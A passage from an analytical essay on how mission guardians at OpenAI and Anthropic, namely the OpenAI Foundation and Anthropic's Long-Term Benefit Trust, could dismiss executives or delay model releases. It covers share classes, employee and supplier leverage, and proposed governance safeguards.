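A listing would also let more investors sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to challenge how directors balance profit against purpose. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough, if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $1 trillion, a figure Bracy mentions as possible, 2% would be $20 billion. Shareholders who sued would still probably lose, because courts must accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve it.

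### Dismissing the chief executive again

In 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss Altman directly. Today the Group's board appoints the chief executive, so his opponents would normally need five of its nine votes.

They could also succeed with four. If Kolter and Christiano agreed with those four, they would have six of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board. The Foundation could then use its Class N shares to replace one of Altman's supporters on the Group's board, and the new director would supply the fifth vote. Before Christiano joined, the same four directors and Kolter would have had only five votes out of ten. His appointment may have been the minimum that the agreement required, but it could decide a close vote. (This assumes that simple majorities are enough and that everyone votes, including Altman.)

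A legal right to dismiss the chief executive wasn't what the directors lacked in 2023, however. Their other sources of support have changed more:

| | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter | Nine directors sit on the Group's board, and the committee's chair gets the same regular information |
| Staff | About 770, most of whom Microsoft could plausibly hire | Thousands, who would be much harder for one employer to hire |
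| Computing | Microsoft was the only supplier | OpenAI has other suppliers, all of whom deal with the company and not the Foundation |
| Partners | Microsoft had a licence that excluded AGI | Microsoft has a large stake and a licence until 2032 that no longer excludes AGI |
| Money | Microsoft was the main investor, and staff were waiting to sell shares | The Foundation has a fortune in OpenAI shares, and the company may list its own |

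Staff are probably less able to leave together than they were in 2023. Microsoft's estimate that year implied a cost of $32 million per person to hire OpenAI's staff and replace their shares. If OpenAI now has 5,000 employees, doing the same for all of them would cost $160 billion. In the earlier coordination model, an employee with such an offer leaves if she expects more than 20% of her colleagues to go, but an employee with shares to lose and no offer leaves only if she expects 60% to go.

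A rival could still hire the few hundred people who matter most, which might do nearly as much damage. Staff who expect to sell their shares after a stock market listing have much the same reason to resist a dismissal before it as those who were waiting for the 2023 share sale. Once they can sell on any trading day, their gains depend less on a single date, although they would see within minutes how the dismissal affected the share price.

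More suppliers would make Microsoft less able to decide the outcome alone. But each supplier would still have to choose whose instructions to follow, and would worry about being paid. Investors could refuse to provide more money until Altman returned. This threat is plausible, because SoftBank used its funding to press for a new structure.

The directors could prepare better than their predecessors by choosing a successor in advance, checking their evidence and briefing suppliers. But any of the nine directors who opposed the plan could warn Altman. Market Basket's board avoided a similar leak in 2025 by working through a committee that excluded Arthur T. Demoulas's remaining ally. OpenAI's Foundation would find this harder, because it has no chief executive of its own and no publicly known staff to oversee the company.

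### Stopping a release

The Foundation has a better chance of stopping a release than of replacing a chief executive. Most employees keep the same boss and job during a delay, so an order to delay probably falls within what Barnard called their zone of indifference. The committee doesn't need to find a successor or a new team, and Kolter's testimony suggests that managers have already accepted such orders.

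If they refused, the Foundation could replace the Group's directors or sue under its contract, and the attorney general could sue under his agreement. A court might act only after the release, but that could still be worthwhile because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though not one whose weights it has published.

A long delay would be harder to maintain. Rivals would release their own models, customers might leave, and staff might doubt the value of their shares. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that safeguards at one company do society little good if competitors take the opportunities it gives up. The Foundation's board could also narrow the committee's authority under this pressure. It would have to warn California's attorney general first, but nine of the 11 people voting would also be directors of the company losing money.

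The committee's greater difficulty is knowing when to stop a release. Its members are part-time directors who must judge the work of thousands of specialists. Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have dedicated staff, and Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" while the company "ensures safety". The Foundation could demand that the Group provide researchers, or it could pay outside experts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders can do at least some of this work.

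### Too weak or too powerful

OpenAI and the attorneys general have a reasonable case that the Foundation's control is real. It can replace the whole board, its committee has delayed releases, and the two attorneys general can take it to court. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general during the negotiations that it was complying with its legal obligations and "will remain fully compliant". Jennings described a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The 2023 board had broader authority over the business, but no comparable agreement that an attorney general could enforce.

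The coalition and its allies reply that these powers mean little if the people who hold them think like the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports a complaint that Foundation directors largely defer to Altman. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the directors may not always defer to him, but those who joined afterwards haven't publicly opposed him on anything comparable.

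Fried and Reiter have almost the opposite worry, that the restructuring did little to reduce the risk of directors causing another crisis by doing too much. The company's charter even protects directors from liability when they put the mission ahead of profit on safety issues. The attorneys general might make a crisis more likely by pressing the Foundation to ignore investors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have dismissed Altman as the 2023 board did.

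Their description of the powers is convincing, but the current directors seem unlikely to use them so aggressively. Most are experienced business leaders, and nine would also have to deal with the consequences at the Group. For now, the coalition's fear of too little supervision seems better founded, and the Hugging Face incident reinforces it. This could change, because the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and a few appointments could produce a very different majority.

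If the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares could protect its managers from investors rather than protect the public. A hostile bidder could buy most of the ordinary shares and still be unable to appoint any directors. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI was reportedly considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy control.

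## Anthropic's trust, founders and employee votes

The OpenAI Foundation alone holds the shares that carry the right to choose OpenAI's directors. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides similar powers among three groups. An independent trust chooses most of the directors, the founders control almost every other shareholder vote, and employees have had their own votes since the company listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's staff would therefore have a legal say in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when OpenAI's staff had none and decided the outcome by threatening to leave.

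### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a *purpose trust*, which means its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of looking after named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic created a special class of shares for the trust, called Class T. These shares carry no claim on profits but let the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

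According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the nominations committee of Anthropic's board. Its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The founders therefore hear about a new trustee in advance and can object, but the right to notice does not let them veto the appointment.

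The trust gained its board seats gradually. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trust to choose one director at first and a majority within about four years. The trust's first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in 2025. In February 2026, the trust gained the right to fill four of seven seats. By mid-April it had added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis.

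Kreps resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The trust therefore had four directors on the board for less than seven weeks that spring, then three of six for months. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

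### How shareholders could change the trust before the listing

The designers wanted a trust that nobody could easily undo when a lot was at stake, but they didn't expect to get an untried arrangement right first time. Anthropic explained in 2023 that most changes would need the trustees' agreement. As a failsafe, it added an *override vote*, a vote by which others can remove or change a mission guardian against its will. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would rise as the trust gained seats.

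It was hard to find this failsafe in the documents. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a supermajority rule from an earlier version of the charter, which shareholders could satisfy in either of two ways:

- Enough of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A shares (which investors bought in an early funding round), and at least 75% of the votes of the other investors' preferred shares.
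- At least 85% of all general votes, leaving out the trust's own.

Investors couldn't use the first route without the founders, and holders of just over 15% of the votes could block the second. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* expressed doubt that this was the failsafe Anthropic had described, and suggested that the real one might be in the trust agreement. The charter in force in October 2026, which loops read, allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust consented. Any power to override unwilling trustees therefore had to be in the agreement, which Anthropic had kept private.

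Anthropic filed that agreement and an agreement among the founders with its registration statement on 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). For more than three years before that, outsiders had to judge the trust without knowing who could abolish it.

### Five classes of shares

The listing closed on 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced. The new structure separates votes from money much more sharply than the old one did:

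| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them, however many shares exist | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
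| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |

The *general vote* covers nearly everything shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The trust elects the other four, though according to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, one of these needs an additional approval. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the listing closed, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" board. An empty seat counts towards an authorised majority but can't cast a vote.

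Class F gives the founders control without requiring a large financial stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Class F carries 50.1% of the general vote however much they give away. In its filing, Anthropic warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

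The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to describe him as a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, Class F also divides 60 to 40, and the public investors, who normally have no influence, decide the result. In a vote like that, two proxies described by Rijo would matter more, because they let Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to two charities.

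Lichtenberg reports that Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, so five would have to leave. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, and shareholders could replace only some directors in any one year. Class T has no expiry date, but the filing also provides for its end, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even without the trust, directors would have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose.

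### Who can overrule the trust now

Employees get Class E shares because of disputes between the founders and the trust. One of Mowshowitz's main conclusions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He is a commentator working from the October filing, and his conclusion does not state the majorities required, which are set by the trust agreement and the charter.

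Other descriptions of Class E are vaguer. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would have tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes votes on "specified protections". All three accounts would be right if the founders can remove the trust's powers only with the employees' approval.

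The exact majority required would matter in a close dispute. If 60% of employees opposed the trust, they would have a simple majority but not two-thirds. It would matter much less in a dispute like OpenAI's, where about 91% of employees signed the letter to the board. If Anthropic's employees were that united, and each had an equal vote, they would pass any threshold up to 90%.

If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed both how the override works and who holds it. Before the listing, the charter required outside investors to take part in an override. Now Anthropic's leaders and employees hold that power.

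### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Suppose the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks. They couldn't dismiss him themselves, because the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to go through the board:

1. The trustees find out whether their directors will vote to dismiss him, and replace any who won't. If they decide such things by majority, at least three of the four current trustees must agree.
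2. They make sure all four of their seats are full. With four directors they can win by four votes to three. With three they can only tie with the other side, and a tied motion fails.
3. The board dismisses him and names a successor.
4. He stays on the board. The general vote fills his seat, the founders control that vote, and under Delaware law directors can't remove one another.

The second step gives Amodei's supporters their best chance to prevent the dismissal. If whoever must approve filling the trust's fourth seat sided with him, they might keep that seat empty. Delay would also help him, and Anthropic's trust took at least four months to fill its last vacancy.

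The fourth step would make the weeks after the vote uncomfortable, because both Amodeis would still be Anthropic directors, entitled to most of the information the board receives, while they organised against the board's decision. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, lost their board seats at OpenAI.

Several groups might then try to reverse it:

| Who objects | What they could lawfully do | How long it would probably take |
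|---|---|---|
| The founders alone | Keep their three seats and win any general vote, but not remove the trust's directors | A shareholder meeting needs at least ten days' notice |
| The founders and employees together | Overrule the trust, if Mowshowitz's reading is right | Ten days or more for a meeting, or less if the rules allow written votes |
| Public investors | Sue over the procedure or over how directors balanced profit and purpose | Months |
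| Amazon, Google and other partners | Enforce their contracts | Whatever the contracts allow |

It might be quicker for the founders to use the general vote to rewrite the bylaws, as the Redstone family's company did at CBS. A bylaw requiring five of Anthropic's seven directors to approve a dismissal would stop the trust's majority from approving one alone. Whether the founders could pass such a bylaw depends on what the charter lets the general vote change, and a well-drafted charter would prevent it.

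If the trust's directors followed the rules when dismissing Amodei, a court would be unlikely to reinstate him, as Market Basket's dismissed chief executive found. But the court would probably enforce a valid override just as readily, so the directors could lose their seats in the same month that they won in court.

### Pressure from suppliers and founders

An override vote would take at least several days, and OpenAI's board gave in within five days. So informal pressure could still decide the outcome before anyone counted the votes.

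Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports, but all of it is Class N. They couldn't gain influence by selling, because Class N shares become Class A in the hands of an unrelated buyer and Class A never has more than 49.9% of the general vote. Their influence comes from what they sell to Anthropic. Together with other suppliers, they provide the computers it needs, and some of them also lend it money:

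- Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its chips. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".
- Google had $10 billion of conditional funding left to provide after the listing. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets attached to Google's funding before it published the agreement.
- AMD has up to $2.5 billion left to invest as it delivers chips and Anthropic puts them to use.

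These terms wouldn't let a supplier demand that Amodei return, and Zinner points out that nobody has shown a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic. But a messy dismissal could cost Anthropic money even if no supplier took sides. If customers left and revenue missed a target, Anthropic might not receive some of Google's money.

Anthropic could afford that for a while. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and accompanying private share sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months from the end of September. OpenAI's board had no such reserve in 2023. Anthropic is much more exposed over a longer period. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, so it will need lenders and investors who trust whoever is in charge.

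The founders could do more damage than the suppliers. They include Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they have already left one AI company together to start another. California wouldn't enforce a non-compete clause against them, and few investors would refuse to fund them. They would also have a lot to lose. At the listing price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a fall of a fifth would cost each of them about $4 billion on paper. (The 80% they have pledged to give away makes this a weaker deterrent, though a founder may care a good deal about what that money could do.)

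### When staff can vote as well as leave

In every earlier dispute, staff had influence only because they could stop work or resign, and owners had to guess how many would. In the earlier example of a letter with 90 signatures, an owner who knew that only 20 people were sure to leave could have held firm. If the same 90 people had Class E shares, all their votes would count, including those of people who would never have resigned, so the trust couldn't win by betting that few would leave.

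This gives staff more power and makes it easier to use. Market Basket's workers showed how much they cared by going six weeks without pay. An employee can vote for a popular chief executive in a minute, knowing as little about the board's reasons as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's trustees would therefore need to be ready to explain their reasons before the vote.

A vote might also calm the dispute. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so anyone who left for a rival before the vote would weaken their own side, which gives them a reason to wait for the result. If the founders then failed to win enough employee votes, some of their supporters might accept the outcome as fair, and the new chief executive's orders would more easily fall within what Barnard called their zone of indifference.

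The vote count could also start a walkout. Suppose 45% of employees vote to overrule the trust and the proposal fails. Each of them now knows that nearly half of her colleagues agree with her. In the earlier coordination model, an employee leaves if she expects more than 20% of her colleagues to go, provided a rival has offered to hire her whole team and replace her shares. A walkout could therefore start even if some of those who voted against a dismissal wouldn't resign over it.

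Money would also influence the vote. Staff at newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares, and a dismissal during that time would threaten those sales, much as Altman's dismissal threatened the OpenAI share sale. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for safety. The founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, so Class E could protect the trust if the founders abandoned the mission. It would protect the trust least if staff and founders wanted to take the same risk.

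### Does an override make guardians prudent?

Fried and Reiter, the critics of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, defended Anthropic's design in May 2026, before anyone outside the company knew the listing terms. In their view, guardians who know they can lose their powers will use them only when they have a strong argument. The designers' case for a trust that is independent but removable is similar. Trustees with no financial stake can resist investors, and they can be removed if they prove foolish or captured.

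A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a dismissal is worth 20 to the mission if it holds, and the trust loses 30 if the other side overrules it, because it then has no power left for the next dispute. With a probability *q* of an override, the trustees should act only if

20(1 − *q*) > 30*q*,

which means that *q* must be below 40%. If the danger is more serious and the dismissal is worth 60, they should act even if the chance of an override is as high as two in three. So the threat of an override does discourage minor interventions more than major ones.

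The weakness is that *q* measures how unpopular a dismissal would be, which may have little to do with whether it is right. If staff admire the chief executive and expect to become rich under him, *q* could be 90% however strong the evidence for dismissal is. The trustees would then act only if the dismissal were worth more than 270. They might call this prudence, but outsiders could not tell whether they had simply given up.

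The listing terms also affect Fried and Reiter's argument. They trusted the override because investors, who lose money when guardians make mistakes, could use it, but public investors now appear to have little part in it. The founders own about a tenth of the company and many employees also own shares, so they would lose some money from a foolish dismissal. But the trust is also supposed to check their work, so giving them the override protects managers from the guardians at least as much as it protects investors. The designers could answer that public investors would be a worse choice, because the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and someone who has just bought shares has made no commitment to that mission.

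### The trust's critics

Of the complaints about the trust, the one its terms best support is that it is too weak. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. The trust also has no outside defender like the two attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, because Anthropic chose a purpose trust over a charity. Lawyers who worked on the trust explained in 2023 that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders could sue to enforce its terms. If the company and its main shareholders broke those terms, it isn't obvious who would sue.

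Those who think the trust is strong can point to its four seats, which are a majority of the board. Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't change that. A board majority gives the trust a great deal of power when nobody is considering an override.

A second complaint is about who the trustees are. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which the prospectus puts first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had that background, but he left in 2024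 for a government post and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

Trustees who only choose directors may not need to understand how a model is trained. But the directors they chose have backgrounds similar to their own. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former official. They can hire experts, but they would still depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them that something was wrong. Aghion and Tirole would expect real authority to end up with those staff.

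The charge of secrecy has weakened. On 22 October 2026 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and complained that it could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, when it filed to sell shares to the public, but loops had argued that the public deserved to see the agreement whether or not Anthropic listed. Little is known about what the trustees discuss or whether managers have ever changed a plan because of them, although Anthropic's (2026) public benefit report ends with a short commentary from the trust.

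These arguments are untested because the trust has never openly opposed Anthropic's managers. At least one director has testified under oath that OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models, but nothing comparable seems to be public about Anthropic's trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. The trust's most visible decisions so far have been appointments that the company was happy to announce. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders Bernanke might someday have to vote against, warmly welcomed him in Anthropic's statement when he became a trustee.

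## Measures that would make a mission guardian's powers hold

Anthropic's trust has never had to enforce an unpopular decision. OpenAI's board tried to enforce one in 2023 and failed. In 2025 and 2026, scholars and campaigners proposed several remedies, mostly concerning the guardian's resources, staff pay and openness. The case for other measures, such as preparing a successor or binding a cloud provider during a dispute, is based largely on what went wrong in earlier disputes.

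### The guardian's own staff and lawyers

Part-time directors who get all their information from the company's managers can seldom challenge those managers. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called for full-time staff and outside experts for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and for a Foundation chief executive independent of the company. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but Not For Private Gain could find no oversight staff or chief executive. It also couldn't tell whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers.

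One of the new hires is Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. According to OpenAI, he leads a programme that will fund independent testing of AI models. He presumably understands the company's models well, but running a grant programme gives him no authority over them.

The Foundation could afford its own specialists. Thirty of them at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, less than it gave away in 2025. The company must already lend it staff free of charge, but borrowed employees would depend on the company for promotion, so the Foundation should hire its own. Even its own staff might hope to work for the company later, and California probably wouldn't enforce a contract that barred them from doing so.

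The Foundation has a right to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees. Anthropic's trust started with less. It had a right to advance notice of "certain key actions", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Fried and Reiter, who read the charter in force before the listing, put this at five days' notice of some major transactions, which is hardly long enough to hire an expert.

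A right to ask questions also helps little if the guardian doesn't know what to ask. OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest that staff should report any serious incident to the guardian within a day, without waiting for a request. This rule could still fail if managers classify incidents as minor. And if the guardian uses every report to overrule managers, they will probably write fewer reports, much as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

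### A successor and an explanation

OpenAI's directors gave their interim chief executive less than a day's notice in 2023 and never properly explained the dismissal to staff. A guardian could avoid both mistakes by preparing four things before the vote:

- A successor who has agreed in writing to serve and has read the evidence.
- An outside lawyer's check of the main allegations, including interviews with the people who made them.
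- A statement of reasons that staff can read the same day.
- A list of the banks, suppliers and investors to call, with someone they already know making each call.

Preparation costs some money, but the main risk is a leak. Market Basket's directors reduced this risk in 2025 by working through a small committee. A company can also keep an emergency plan that names a successor in case the chief executive dies or falls ill. Asking that person to update the plan every year wouldn't alarm anyone.

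The successor may still change sides, as Mira Murati did. A full explanation could also expose witnesses or lead to a defamation suit, so lawyers will want to cut it until it explains very little. The guardian should probably resist some of this advice, because a vague statement has drawbacks too.

### Delays and outside reviews

A guardian whose only power is to dismiss people must either do nothing or start a crisis. It also needs smaller powers, such as delaying a release, ordering more tests or bringing in outside reviewers. Staff have less reason to rebel against these steps than against a dismissal.

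At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether to release it, but the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, couldn't tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on the company's releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave those decisions to the board. Anthropic could fix this by giving a committee of the trust's directors a written power to delay releases.

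Outside review is already starting. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic also plans to admit embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz. Reviewers like these would be more useful to a guardian if it could choose them, set their questions and receive their findings before managers edit them.

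Delaying a launch loses sales and may let rivals catch up. A power to delay can also fail if it defines a launch too narrowly. A company might call a launch a "limited preview", or use a dangerous model only internally. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's older safety framework covers models in internal use, while its newer one largely covers those it offers to outsiders. The guardian's power should cover internal use and any release to outsiders, including limited previews.

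### Suppliers, investors and hiring

Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025). The article calls partners like Microsoft, and employees paid in shares, "superstakeholders", because they have the same reasons as shareholders to want profit and can also cripple the company by leaving. Most protections for a mission restrain ordinary shareholders but do little to restrain superstakeholders.

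The earlier cases suggest that the main cloud and investment contracts should include a standstill clause. The partner would promise that, for 90 days after a guardian dismisses an executive or delays a release, it would keep supplying the company on the same terms, follow instructions from a named person, and not recruit the company's team. The first two promises are ordinary contract terms, but the promise not to recruit is legally much riskier.

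An agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can be a crime under American competition law, unless it is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over promises not to recruit one another's employees, and some of them later paid $415 million to settle a class action. But in 2021 a federal appeals court in California upheld a no-recruiting clause between two healthcare staffing agencies because it supported their work together.

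State law supports the same conclusion. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that courts should judge restraints in contracts between businesses by whether they are reasonable. But in 2007 a lower court refused to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire clause that covered employees who had never worked for the client.

A safer clause would therefore be short and narrow. It could stop the partner from making a public offer to a whole team, or from setting up a subsidiary for that team, while leaving individuals free to apply for jobs there. Even that might fail in court, since cloud companies compete with AI developers for the same researchers. The clause also wouldn't bind rivals that haven't signed it, and a partner as rich as Microsoft might break it and pay damages.

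Suppliers would want something in return, such as higher prices. *Amoral Drift* discusses another approach, raising money in ways that penalise the company for abandoning its mission. One type of bond needn't be repaid if the company meets its social goals, while another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders give those goals up. The company could then pay suppliers and staff in cash instead of shares. Finding enough lenders who care about the mission is difficult, especially for a company that needs as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic.

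### Consent for weights and licences

A partner with its own copy of a model's weights and the right to modify them can continue the work after a dispute with the company. Any transfer of weights to another organisation should therefore require the guardian's approval, as should any licence broad enough to let its holder replace the company.

The OpenAI Foundation must already approve sales of material assets, but a licence may not count as a sale. In the charter they read, Fried and Reiter found no comparable veto for Anthropic's trust. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a say over licences but no clear say over sales. A good approval clause would name sales, licences, mergers and copies, whichever entity in the group carries them out.

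A company could also build the rule into its computers, so that nobody can export the weights without a digital key held by the guardian. This would work faster than a lawsuit. But developers often copy weights to new data centres, and needing the guardian's approval for each copy would soon become a nuisance. The guardian could instead approve a list of secure sites in advance and look closely only at new partners. Neither the clause nor the key would recover weights that Microsoft or anyone else already has, and an engineer with enough access might get around the key.

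### Shares that don't reward an exodus

*Amoral Drift* considers share awards that pay more if a company meets safety goals and less if it has accidents, and sees two problems with them. The first is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over people's pay. The paper suggests using an external referee like Anthropic's trust. The second problem is that awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.

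These awards would make staff care more about safety, but they wouldn't stop staff from panicking that a share sale might collapse, as OpenAI's employees had reason to in 2023. A company could guarantee that a planned sale goes ahead at a fixed minimum price whoever is chief executive. If the shares fell below that price, the company would have to cover the difference. On a $10 billion sale, a fall of a fifth would cost it $2 billion.

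The earlier coordination model suggests that protecting the share price during a dispute would help only a little. When a rival offers to hire everyone and replace their shares, each employee leaves if she expects more than 20% of her colleagues to go. If her present shares keep their value during the dispute, that threshold rises only to 25%. If no rival can make the offer, it rises to 75%. Restraining the rival therefore matters much more than protecting the share price, although it is legally harder.

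California law limits harsher terms. Employers there can generally cancel unvested shares when someone resigns, but they usually can't penalise someone for joining a competitor by taking back benefits already earned. Since January 2026 the state has also banned most contracts that make workers repay money if they leave. A term that punished people for signing a protest letter might also breach federal labour law, which protects most employees who act together over working conditions.

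### Outsiders who can sue

Someone has to be able to sue if the guardian's powers are ignored or the guardian doesn't use them. *Amoral Drift* explains that at a nonprofit, typically only a director or the attorney general can do this. A single dissenting director of OpenAI's Foundation might therefore be able to sue, but the other directors could decline to keep that person on the board. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a charity's director can continue a lawsuit after losing their seat, but the ruling might not help here because OpenAI's Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

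Anthropic's trust has a different gap. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce its terms. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders may sue trustees who harm the company, but are unlikely to sue those who allow something profitable and unsafe.

Delaware law lets the creator of a purpose trust name someone to enforce it. Anthropic could therefore give that role to a university or a safety organisation and put money for legal fees in a separate account. OpenAI could sign a similar contract covering its committee's powers. Krafton's case supports this approach because Krafton couldn't dismiss the person who sued.

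Outsiders with a right to sue may use it for bad reasons. A rival could fund a case to slow the company down, and discovery could expose the company's secrets. Limiting the right to one or two named organisations, and to specific breaches such as an unauthorised release, would reduce these risks. But a named organisation can become reluctant to sue, particularly if the company funds its other work.

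### Published documents

Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it's hard to know how well these companies are governed because they don't have to publish much. Anthropic's listing ended some of this secrecy, but an earlier version of its charter shows why secrecy matters. For certain matters, that version could require approval from 61% of the directors or from one director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors are only 57% of the seven-member board. The list of matters was in a private agreement, so nobody outside could tell whether the trust's majority could dismiss the chief executive on its own. loops found that Anthropic had removed this rule from the charter by October 2026.

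Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the 2024 document that sets out the safety committee's authority, and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing. It also calls on the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions when it makes them.

Publishing the rules takes little effort and helps staff and suppliers see whose order is valid. It also shows opponents the loopholes, although managers and their lawyers already know most of them. Publishing good rules doesn't ensure that a company follows them.

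### A three-month delay

Suppose a safety committee orders a developer to delay a new model by three months, and the managers object. The delay would cost the company $3 billion in profit. If the model has a serious flaw, it would cause $100 billion of harm, and testing during the delay would prevent 80% of that.

The delay benefits society overall if the chance of a flaw is above 3.75%, so a committee that puts the chance at 5% and managers who put it at 2% could disagree in good faith. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the delay makes financial sense for the company only above 37.5%. If the committee's estimate falls between those two thresholds, managers who serve investors will object even if they accept it.

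| When | Without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The committee sees the company's own test results a week before launch | The guardian's staff have tested the model and written down what must change |
| Day 1 | Managers reply that the risk is within the company's limits, and the committee has no evidence of its own | The guardian sends its order and reasons to managers, staff and hosting companies |
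| Week 2 | Managers offer large customers a "limited preview", arguing that it isn't a release | The order covers previews and internal use, and no new partner can get the weights |
| Week 4 | Investors complain, and staff worry about their share sale | Outside reviewers are at work, and the share sale goes ahead |
| Week 6 | The committee gives way in return for a promise of later tests | Managers argue their case at a hearing, and the guardian can end the delay early |
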